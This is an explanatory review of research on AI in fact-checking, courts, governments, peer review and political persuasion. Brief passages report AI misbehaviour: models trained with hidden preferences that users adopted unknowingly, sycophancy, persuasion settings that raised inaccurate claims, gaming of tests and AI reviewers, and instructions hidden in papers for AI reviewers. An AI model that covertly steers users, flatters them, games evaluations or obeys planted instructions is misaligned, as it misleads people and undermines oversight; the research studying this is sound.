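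They describe AI writing as an addition to human work. As one piece of evidence, they note that 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal, and they take this to mean that people were satisfied with the AI's note. But people may also have stopped writing because the AI had already written a note. If total output rose to 1.86 times its old level and the Community Writer produced 52% of it, everyone else produced 0.48 × 1.86 ≈ 0.89 of the old total. That would be a fall of about a tenth, though the calculation is rough and the two figures come from different months.

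Human raters have the final vote, but they see only a small part of what the AI produces. During four weeks in June, the largest list contained about 683,000 posts. The Community Writer narrowed them down as follows:

1. A model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note kept about 117,000.
2. Language models researched these posts and drafted notes for about 77,000.
3. Further models rejected drafts that seemed unlikely to succeed, which left about 9,000 posts with a submitted note.
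4. Human raters approved notes on 946.

After submission, another model monitors the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three. This saves volunteers' time and helps explain why the Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings. But SpaceXAI trained several of these models on past ratings, so they select notes that resemble those raters approved before. An accurate note of a kind that raters have tended to dislike may never be rated.

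Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, provide a more independent test. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, but the estimated advantage among right-leaning raters was only about one point. Raters more often said the AI notes had good sources (58%, against 51% for human notes) and less often called them biased (15% against 22%).

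X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13% compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so on posts that had both kinds of note, the human one came first two thirds of the time. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm's penalty pulls their scores (intercepts) closer to zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, 0.21 compared with 0.18. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that across the platform, a larger share of AI notes reached helpful status, 14.1% compared with 9.0% of human notes. That comparison doesn't match AI and human notes on the same posts, and AI writers work on posts for which users have already requested a note.

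The AI's most distinctive fault was correcting posts that didn't need correction. When raters found fault with a note, they marked it as unnecessary 37% of the time for AI notes and 26% of the time for human notes. They often did so for AI notes because the AI had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

Claims about current events are even harder to check. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built an AI writer for the 2026 US midterms and still approves each note herself. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she explains that official websites can settle a claim about when polling places close. For a video of a ballot worker doing something odd, the AI has to find out where and when it happened, and reliable reports may not exist yet. She has also learned that an accurate, neutrally worded note may still not persuade raters.

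In X's "collaborative notes", an AI drafts a note on request and people improve it through ratings and suggestions. Only 1.8% of these notes reach helpful status, although they often cover posts that attract no other notes. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* raises concerns about relying on Grok, X's own model, because Musk has said he worked to make it "less woke" and because it has given false information about a terrorist attack and the Holocaust. Li and Bakker's independent AI writer also used Grok to search for evidence, so separate AI writers may share its blind spots.

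### Forethought's five proposals

The research organisation Forethought wants to extend this kind of checking far beyond one social network. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What exists already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes across the web | Any online content, plus readers' reactions | A short note beside a questionable claim | AI note-writers on X, and community notes on Meta's platforms |
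| Rhetoric highlighting | A text and the works it cites | Marks on loaded language, selective quotation and misused sources | Early assessment software, but no smooth reading tool |
| Reliability tracking | A public figure's past statements | Ratings for factual claims, predictions and promises | Early prototypes |
| Epistemic virtue tests | A model's answers to test questions | Public scores for honesty, bias, flattery and precision | Tests of single traits, such as political bias |
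| Provenance tracing | A claim and the documents behind it | A tree of sources, with a reliability score for each link | Parts, such as citation tracking |

**Notes across the web** would cost little for popular content. Forethought guesses that checking a short post takes about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and costs between 1 and 10 cents. The design's main weakness is its use of prediction. To get notes out quickly, an AI would estimate whether a large majority of readers will find a note helpful, and real reactions would correct the estimate later. On X, by contrast, no note appears before people have voted. The estimate would also depend on who reads the site. If nearly all of a site's readers belong to one camp, their consensus doesn't show that people from different camps agree.

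**Rhetoric highlighting** would have an AI compare each sentence with its sources and underline possible tricks. Checking an hour's reading, at 30 pages of 20 sentences each, would take 3 million tokens if each sentence needed five model calls of 1,000 tokens. Forethought estimates the cost at between one dollar and hundreds of dollars, too much for everyday reading but affordable for a widely read article. Tricks are also hard to define, since a report on a famine can be both emotional and accurate. Forethought also suggests a citation checker for writers, which avoids much of this difficulty because a person can open the cited paper and see whether the AI is right.

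**Reliability tracking** would sample a speaker's statements and compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with later events, and promises with what the speaker did. Assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The sample size limits how well the ratings can separate people with similar records. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen claims are true, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a rival with 75 may be just as reliable. Speakers might sue over low scores. They could also raise their scores by deleting old mistakes or saying only safe things, so Forethought suggests tracking deletions and how interesting a person's claims are. For controversial subjects, it suggests letting users choose which sources they trust, but then each camp could produce its own ratings of the same politician.

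**Epistemic virtue tests** would check AI models for bias, flattery and poor calibration. In a "flip test", testers ask the same question twice and change only which company or ideology benefits, or which answer the user seems to want. A difference between the answers reveals bias or flattery. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Testers measure it with a proper scoring rule, under which a model gets its best expected score by stating its actual probability estimate. One such rule sets a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model's actual estimate is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

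Developers could train a model to pass known tests without making it more honest elsewhere, so Forethought recommends changing the testing methods from time to time. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) includes a test that may be harder to game. It measures whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related matters with the AI. Few users would look up these scores, so their effect would depend on journalists, developers, and rules that require testing.

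**Provenance tracing** is the most ambitious of the five. It would split documents into single claims, follow each one back through its citations and flag sources that only cite one another. If software gets each link right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of a five-link chain right only 77% of the time. People can usually agree on whether one document cites another, but scoring the reliability of each source requires judgement. Forethought also expects the system to make most sense at a large scale, so developers would find it hard to learn from a small version.

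All five tools are most useful when many people use them, but most people won't seek them out. Forethought therefore suggests building them into existing platforms or aiming them at experts. Other people would then benefit from the experts' work, just as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never see the data. Forethought expects the largest benefit to come from deterrence, because people lie less when they think they'll get caught.

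### Good tools and justified trust

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that building such tools will become easier than working out which ones deserve trust. Many useful tools don't exist today because nobody has invested in developing them. As AI takes over research and programming, anyone with enough computing power could build strong versions quickly.

Community Notes offers some early support for this. Within a year of X allowing AI writers to contribute, one of them was writing more than half of the displayed notes, but each note still needed about ten human ratings.

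One of the two main dangers Forethought sees is "epistemic misalignment", in which a tool leads people away from the truth and nobody can tell. This can happen when developers have no clear measure of quality. A tool trained on human approval may learn to satisfy people instead of informing them, and using another AI as the judge may pass on that AI's errors or enlarge them. The danger is smallest in forecasting, where events eventually show who was right, and greatest in conceptual research, where people may mistake a satisfying explanation for a correct one.

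The other risk is "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and wide use makes a tool seem trustworthy, so a mediocre or slanted one could become hard to displace, especially if it recommends itself. Forethought considers this the central risk for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both, an advantage that automation would reduce.

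Its remedies are early adoption of good tools, and open systems that outsiders can audit. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money focus on evaluating tools that richer companies build. These measures all depend on evaluators being able to recognise a reliable tool.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, argues that developers who build an AI to flag misinformation can't confirm that it works without an independent way to check either the claims it flags or its reliability. Otherwise, their reasoning is circular: to know that the flagged claims are misinformation, they must know that the AI selects claims reliably, but to know that, they must already know that the flagged claims are misinformation.

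Looking up facts isn't always enough to check a claim, because true information can mislead. The paper's example is the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency has received about one report of a death after vaccination for every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. That figure is real, but the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths, and people rarely hold anything else to such a high standard of safety. Deciding whether the phrase misleads therefore partly requires judging what readers will infer from it.

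If developers defer to expert consensus, someone still has to choose which experts and which kind of agreement count. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that he thinks will never be overturned, such as that the Sun is a star. An AI could get all 30 right and still judge claims about vaccine mandates poorly, since experts tend to settle the easier questions first.

The circularity objection is stronger for some claims than for others. An election office can confirm when polls close, a reader can compare a quotation with the original, and a forecast can be compared with what happened. On such claims, a checker can build a track record that doesn't depend on its own verdicts. The objection is strongest for claims that nobody can settle independently, and a good record on easy claims is weak evidence that a checker is reliable on these. Forethought draws a similar distinction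 between forecasting and conceptual research.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* concludes that AI should be one source among many human intermediaries who pass on expert knowledge and challenge one another. Human fact-checkers also make mistakes, so the argument depends on competition between them exposing those mistakes, which requires an audience that notices who was right. Forethought's 2024 essay makes the compatible proposal that institutions with different political affiliations verify the same AI, or train their own and compare the answers. But AIs trained on much the same text could agree because they make the same mistakes.

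Community Notes already follows part of this advice. It has no central judge of truth, and human raters with opposing views can reject what the AI writes. But the company that owns the platform also runs the dominant AI writer, so there is less competition among writers than among raters.

X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, which allows some independent checking. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and reproduced the status of 99.7% of notes. This confirms that X applied its published rules, but not that the notes are true. Checking their accuracy requires comparing them with outside evidence, as Allen and colleagues did for notes about COVID-19 and vaccines. Miller and colleagues report that 97% of the notes in that study were entirely accurate. Medicine has more authoritative sources than most political disputes, so the figure may not hold for the claims voters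 disagree on most.

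## AI advice in governments, courts and science

Readers can ignore a mistaken note on X, but if a court or government office acts on a mistaken answer from an AI system, someone may lose wages, a benefit or a licence and have to appeal to get it back. Because of this risk, institutions usually leave the final decision to a person. How much control that person has depends partly on what the system did before the file reached them.

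### From search to signature

Suppose a city official has to decide whether to license a holiday let. AI can enter the decision at several points:

1. **Search.** The system picks out the rules, past cases and pages of the application that look relevant. If it misses an exemption, the official may never learn of it.
2. **Briefing.** It summarises this material, which affects what the dispute seems to be about.
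3. **Draft.** It writes a decision with reasons, so the official edits an argument instead of building one.
4. **Recommendation.** It advises refusal. Disagreeing now takes more work than agreeing.
5. **Sign-off.** The official signs and takes responsibility.

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Under this definition, signing a chatbot's recommendation after a glance is delegation even if the rules say that a human decides, while asking it for background is not. They warn that supervision can become a formality when work is urgent or there is a lot of it. Effective supervision depends on whether the person has the time, information, incentives and attention to contest the output.

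### A Taiwanese law on deepfake advertisements

In 2024 Taiwan used AI at the briefing stage of a national law. Advertisements with fake likenesses of public figures were spreading on social media, so Taiwan convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens wanted to make platforms liable for unsolicited deepfakes, require labels on unsigned advertisements and slow down services that didn't comply. The law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

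The AI's clearest contribution was speed. The 94% fall may reflect the law's effect, but there is no comparison to rule out other reasons why platforms or fraudsters might have changed their behaviour. The fall also doesn't show that the summary was faithful to what the 44 rooms proposed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who include Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, mention no errors in the summary, but they also don't describe checking it against a human one. The arrangement was at least cautious, because citizens made the proposals and legislators still had to pass the law.

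### Debt cases in Los Angeles

In American debt cases, court staff are often the only people who check the plaintiff's claim. When a defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, an uncontested ruling. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's attorneys take about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

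In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

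The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant finds the 4 or 10 most relevant pages in the case file (files average 55 pages). A language model copies the relevant passages from those pages, and software discards any passage it can't find in the file. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and cites the remaining passages. This should prevent users from seeing invented quotations, but the assistant can still misread a real passage or miss a relevant page.

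In a simulated review, 66 law students each judged 12 cases, and the researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant. Students who had it were about 26% faster and, averaged across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The table gives the share of correct judgments, with a simple average in the last row.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
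|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

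Worledge and colleagues want to prevent unjust judgments against debtors, but much of the gain came from students rejecting fewer valid claims. In checks of the payment date, their figures imply that wrongful rejections fell from about 42 to 23 in 204 reviews, while missed defects fell from three to one. The clearest gain for debtors was on requests for too much money, where students caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 without it.

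The court's own staff tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting requests they should reject. In a sample of more than 90 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers examined, although six had disqualifying defects. The students also had ten minutes per case and a checklist. The trial therefore can't show how much the assistant would help attorneys who have four minutes per case and rarely reject requests.

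Changing the defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender altered the assistant's accuracy by less than one percentage point. A harder problem is that the software applies one reading of the law, based on the requirements as they stood in September 2025. Several judges at the court are considering a stricter approach to hearsay. If they adopt it, someone may have to redesign and retest part of the assistant. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that depending on software in this way could make the law harder to change, and they haven't solved this problem.

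### AI reviews at scientific conferences

Before a scientific conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it. AI conferences now have trouble finding enough reviewers. One of the largest, AAAI, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AAAI's organisers ran in response. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check its mathematics, searched for related work and then criticised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

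In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. Of the committee members who responded, 49% said the AI review had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

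These ratings measure opinion, not accuracy. Taking part was voluntary, and authors gave 575 responses about AI reviews and 2,500 about human ones, so different kinds of people may have rated each. Authors were also more enthusiastic about the AI reviews than committee members were, perhaps because those reviews couldn't give their papers a low score.

At ICLR, another large AI conference, reviewers used AI themselves. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied the 75,800 reviews for the conference's 2026 meeting, 21% of which detection software had classed as AI-generated. The reviews it flagged were slightly more alike than the others. The similarity was much stronger in a simulation with 60 papers. When Anthropic's Claude wrote the reviews, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in reviews of 22% of the papers. The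 most common phrases in the real conference reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

AI scores also predicted the conference's decisions less well than human scores did. When one accepted paper was compared with one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped determine which papers the conference accepted. Most papers probably also had more human scores than AI scores, which makes the human average less noisy.

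The stronger objection is that authors can game an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper's source text and AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average, with no new research. Some of that gain may be deserved if the rewrites were clearer, but the researchers attribute it to style. Conference rules generally allow authors to use AI for writing, so this tactic breaks no rule, unlike hiding instructions to the reviewer in the paper.

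Conferences have had little success in controlling reviewers' use of AI. At ICML 2026, some reviewers agreed not to use language models. The organisers put watermarks in the papers' files, flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking that agreement and rejected 497 papers as a result. ICLR's 2027 rules allowed limited assistance if reviewers disclosed it. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, Jessica Hullman reports that software flagged about half of the reviews of her papers as mostly AI-written. Her papers are a small sample, and such software makes mistakes. She proposes that conferences run validated checks on proofs, code and data themselves and leave reviewers to judge whether the work matters.

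### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when the advice is wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. This is a poor measure because it also counts agreement with correct advice, which is not bias.

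Worledge and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted only cases where assisted students accepted a wrong recommendation from the assistant on a point that unaided students judged correctly. They found a few such cases across the requirements, though students caught most of the assistant's errors.

How a system presents its advice seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, while evidence that people could check made them rely on them less. They also cite a trial with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

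People also sometimes ignore advice from machines. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research in which people rejected automation after seeing it make errors, and other research in which they followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. In a trial at ICLR 2025, AI scanned submitted reviews and suggested improvements. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports that 43% of more than 20,000 reviews received suggestions, and Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received them made changes. At AAAI, only 14% of the responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

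That last figure may be too low, because people don't always notice the influence. Hullman describes a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which researchers gave models a preference for particular recommendations and had people use the models for a task. People usually adopted the model's preference, and many thought the idea was their own.

Requiring a human to review the advice is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may seem. In the Los Angeles trial, students with the assistant were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They did slightly worse than the assistant alone at judging whether the request matched the complaint. The students worked under good conditions, with fresh training, exact citations and no backlog. But none of these experiments compares offices that require human review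 with offices that don't, so they can't show how well such a rule works in daily use.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so a judge who overrules a machine may correct an error or introduce one. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judges, lists anchoring on irrelevant numbers, hindsight bias and extreme variation between judges in asylum cases, even though courts assign those cases at random.

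### Decisions that nobody can audit

Appeals and audits may catch errors that reviewers miss, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that three features of AI decisions can together make both ineffective. Suppose a government agency uses a model to screen a million benefit claims a year, and a woman asks why her claim was rejected.

The first obstacle is that it is hard to tell how a model reached its answer. A model can supply reasons, but research suggests that they may not be what produced the answer. A court can cross-examine an official under oath but has no reliable equivalent for a model.

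Reviewing every case is impractical when the volume is high. At four minutes each, reviewing a million decisions would take about 67,000 hours, which is a year's work for more than 30 full-time staff. A second AI system could do the reviewing, but someone would have to establish that it works.

Access can fail as well. Trade secrets, privacy law or the supplier's contract may keep the model and its training data from investigators. (Buying a model can also bring in the supplier's values, which is a separate problem.)

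The obstacles to checking an AI system's advice make one another harder to overcome. An investigator who distrusts the model's explanation could change one detail of a claim and see whether the answer changes, but only with access to the same version of the model. Someone who can't check a million cases could check a random sample, but only if the agency kept adequate records. A sample of 500 cases could estimate a 4% error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. That would help the agency, but it wouldn't tell a claimant whether their own case was decided wrongly.

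Human decisions can be just as hard to reconstruct. The court in Los Angeles had been granting defective judgments, and Worledge and colleagues measured the problem by having law students recheck public files. The files show whether a date or signature is missing, so nobody needed to know what the attorneys had been thinking. An auditor could check an AI system's work on such requirements in the same way. Bail decisions would be harder to check, since they depend on judgement and the file may not contain a right answer.

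Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose matching the safeguards to how AI is used. If a court that used AI to draft internal research memos began using it to recommend bail or sentences, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, require human sign-off and provide a route of appeal. Human sign-off is probably the weakest of these safeguards, given the evidence on automation bias.

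### Keeping language models at arm's length

Better accuracy and complete records would not satisfy every critic. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that governments should keep language models "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They judge proposed uses by six things that democracy is supposed to provide:

- **Equality:** everyone has an equal right to contribute.
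- **Authorisation:** citizens control those who act for them and can hold them to account.
- **Participation:** taking part in public life is good in itself.
- **Conciliation:** people with opposing interests can compromise, and the losers have reason to accept the result.
- **Transformation:** people change their views by engaging with opponents.
- **Collective intelligence:** pooling what people know leads to better decisions.

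Lazar and Manuali's argument relies mainly on conciliation, the settling of conflicts. A voter who loses a majority vote can see why she lost. If a language model writes the consensus text, she can't inspect or reliably repeat the step that went against her, and she can't rule out that someone manipulated the model. Lazar and Manuali conclude that a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable, and that language models don't meet this standard.

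They also oppose AI agents that vote on citizens' behalf, because such agents would treat people's preferences as fixed and remove the participation that gives democracy part of its value. AI facilitation seems mostly harmless to them, but they doubt it will achieve much, because voters' unwillingness to spend time deliberating is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of facilitators.

They are less strict about summaries of public input, and accept that accurate ones would serve democracy well. But they want models held to a higher standard than civil servants, whose individual biases tend to cancel out, because one model can repeat the same bias across far more cases. This concession is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep models well away from formal decisions, since summarizing a consultation is part of making such a decision.

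Lazar and Manuali would rather see language models help informal public debate. Models could translate or simplify official information, answer complicated personal questions that government websites handle badly, moderate discussions and reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism. The two authors didn't think the models of the time were reliable enough, but expected that developers could train and test them for these jobs. One drawback of an arm's-length rule is that a citizen may never learn how a model filtered the news that shaped her vote, whereas she can appeal against a court's decision.

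### The case for machine advisers

Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, proposes nearly the opposite, letting language models replace human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies. His argument starts with the limits of human experts. They are scarce, especially in poorer countries, and need to be booked in advance. They often speak in jargon and rarely know much outside their own field. Some have careers or funders to protect.

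Every member of an assembly can consult a language model at the same time. They can ask it to explain a point again in plain language, relate that point to the decision they face, or connect economics with law or engineering. Unlike a human adviser, it has no career to advance. Špecián worries more about a model's values than about invented facts, because any adviser has to choose what to emphasise, and a model could impose its priorities on the assembly. He would rely on debate and majority voting to contain both dangers. He also suggests training members to ask better questions and having AI advisers argue against each other.

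His case is conceptual, and he presents it as a basis for experiments. Two parts of it look weak. Majority voting filters out errors best when members make them independently, but members who all consult the same model may make the same ones. He also counts it as a strength that a machine adviser is easy to steer, but a member could steer it towards the answer she wants, since models tend to be sycophantic.

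The two arguments apply to different uses:

| Use | Lazar and Manuali | Špecián |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text that settles a dispute | Against | Assembly members should decide |
| Voting on citizens' behalf | Against | Not addressed |
| Summarising public input | Acceptable if demonstrably accurate and neutral | Not addressed |
| Advising legislators | Doubtful | In favour, with safeguards |
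| Helping citizens find and understand information | In favour | Not addressed |

A legislator who asks a model what a pension reform would cost still votes on it, and her constituents can remove her, so they can hold someone responsible even if the model is opaque. This answers part of Lazar and Manuali's objection. But that accountability would not help if legislators accepted the model's advice as readily as people in Anthropic's study did, because they would be defending conclusions they had never examined.

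Neither argument was written for courts or peer review, but the demand for reasons that the losing side can contest applies to both. The Los Angeles assistant partly meets this demand, because a debtor's lawyer could look up every passage it cites. An author who receives an undisclosed AI review has much less basis for contesting it, especially if the reviewer who submitted it can't explain the criticism.

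## How much conversations with AI change beliefs

The trials with law students and peer reviewers tested whether people accept AI advice about a single case or paper. Other experiments test whether a conversation with AI changes people's political beliefs, by how much and for how long. In the largest ones, the conversations did change beliefs, at least in paid surveys and in the short term.

### How researchers measure persuasion

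Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Participants rate how much they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigns each person at random to a treatment group or a control group. In the treatment group, a model tries to win them over to the statement. In the control group, they typically chat with a model about something unrelated.
3. Everyone rates the same statement again.
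4. In some experiments, researchers contact participants weeks or months later and ask for another rating.

The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's. If both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 9 points. The control group's 2-point rise could come from people reconsidering a question they had just answered, which would have happened in the treatment group too.

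An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that a tenth of people moved by 90 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Someone who goes from 60 to 69 has become surer of a view she already held and would probably vote the same way.

### The two studies of December 2025

The larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), reports three experiments in which 76,977 British participants talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. In the average condition, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side. Participants could collect their payment after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes.

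A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Earlier research gave less reason to expect conversation to persuade better than static messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages customised for the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, report that AI-written texts shifted attitudes without any conversation in three experiments with 4,829 people, even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

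The other study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, concerned candidates in real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversation raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate than among supporters. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

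They also tested a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits. The strength of people's existing opinions probably explains much of this difference. By late 2024 most Americans had heard years of argument about Trump, but few had thought much about psychedelics, and people had likely thought little about many of the 707 British issues too. If this explanation is right, chatbots have the most influence on questions that get little public attention, including much of what councils and agencies decide.

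### What raised persuasion and what it cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions. They also used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of the models' claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points | Higher, when later training was the same |
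| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 points | 12.5 points lower |
| Extra training for persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points lower |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 points | Lower (62% instead of 78% for the newer GPT-4o) |
| Information about the user | +0.4 points | – |

Tailoring messages to each person added less to persuasion than anything else in the table, although much of the public worry about AI persuasion is about tailoring. Some psychological techniques, such as reframing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Extra training brought a small open model to about the level of a much larger commercial one, so restricting the biggest models would not stop everyone who wants a persuasive system from getting one.

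The changes that made the models most persuasive also tended to make them produce more checkable claims. Across conditions, the number of claims accounted for about 44% of the variation in persuasion.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. A participant in those conversations would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. The estimated effect of those conversations was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

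Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," says David Rand, who worked on both December studies, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Accuracy may drop because a model told to supply ever more facts runs out of true ones.

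Vargiu and Nai report that in the election study, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models, even though Lin and colleagues had told all of the models to stay factual. Two campaigns using the same model and the same instructions to stay factual could therefore mislead voters to different degrees.

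### AI against debating champions and canvassers

For a long time, AI apparently persuaded no better than people did. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour.

Newer models have done better against more skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

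| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters' row compares them with the AI in the same experiment, where the AI did slightly better than its overall average. Their coaching lasted eight hours and included a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No individual human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported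 it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower pace also gave participants more time to think of objections between messages, so the result can't separate the effect of fewer claims from the effect of pace.

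Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to participants' sense that it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Even honest persuasion depends on people examining the reasons they hear, and someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes is unlikely to examine many of them.

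In discussions between people, justifying a view well may matter more than raising a new point. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 6,232 statements from 116 small groups at American colleges. Groups moved towards the positions their members voiced support for, and this link was stronger when members justified their views well. Points new to the discussion had no comparable effect. The evidence is observational, and a well-justified statement can still be false.

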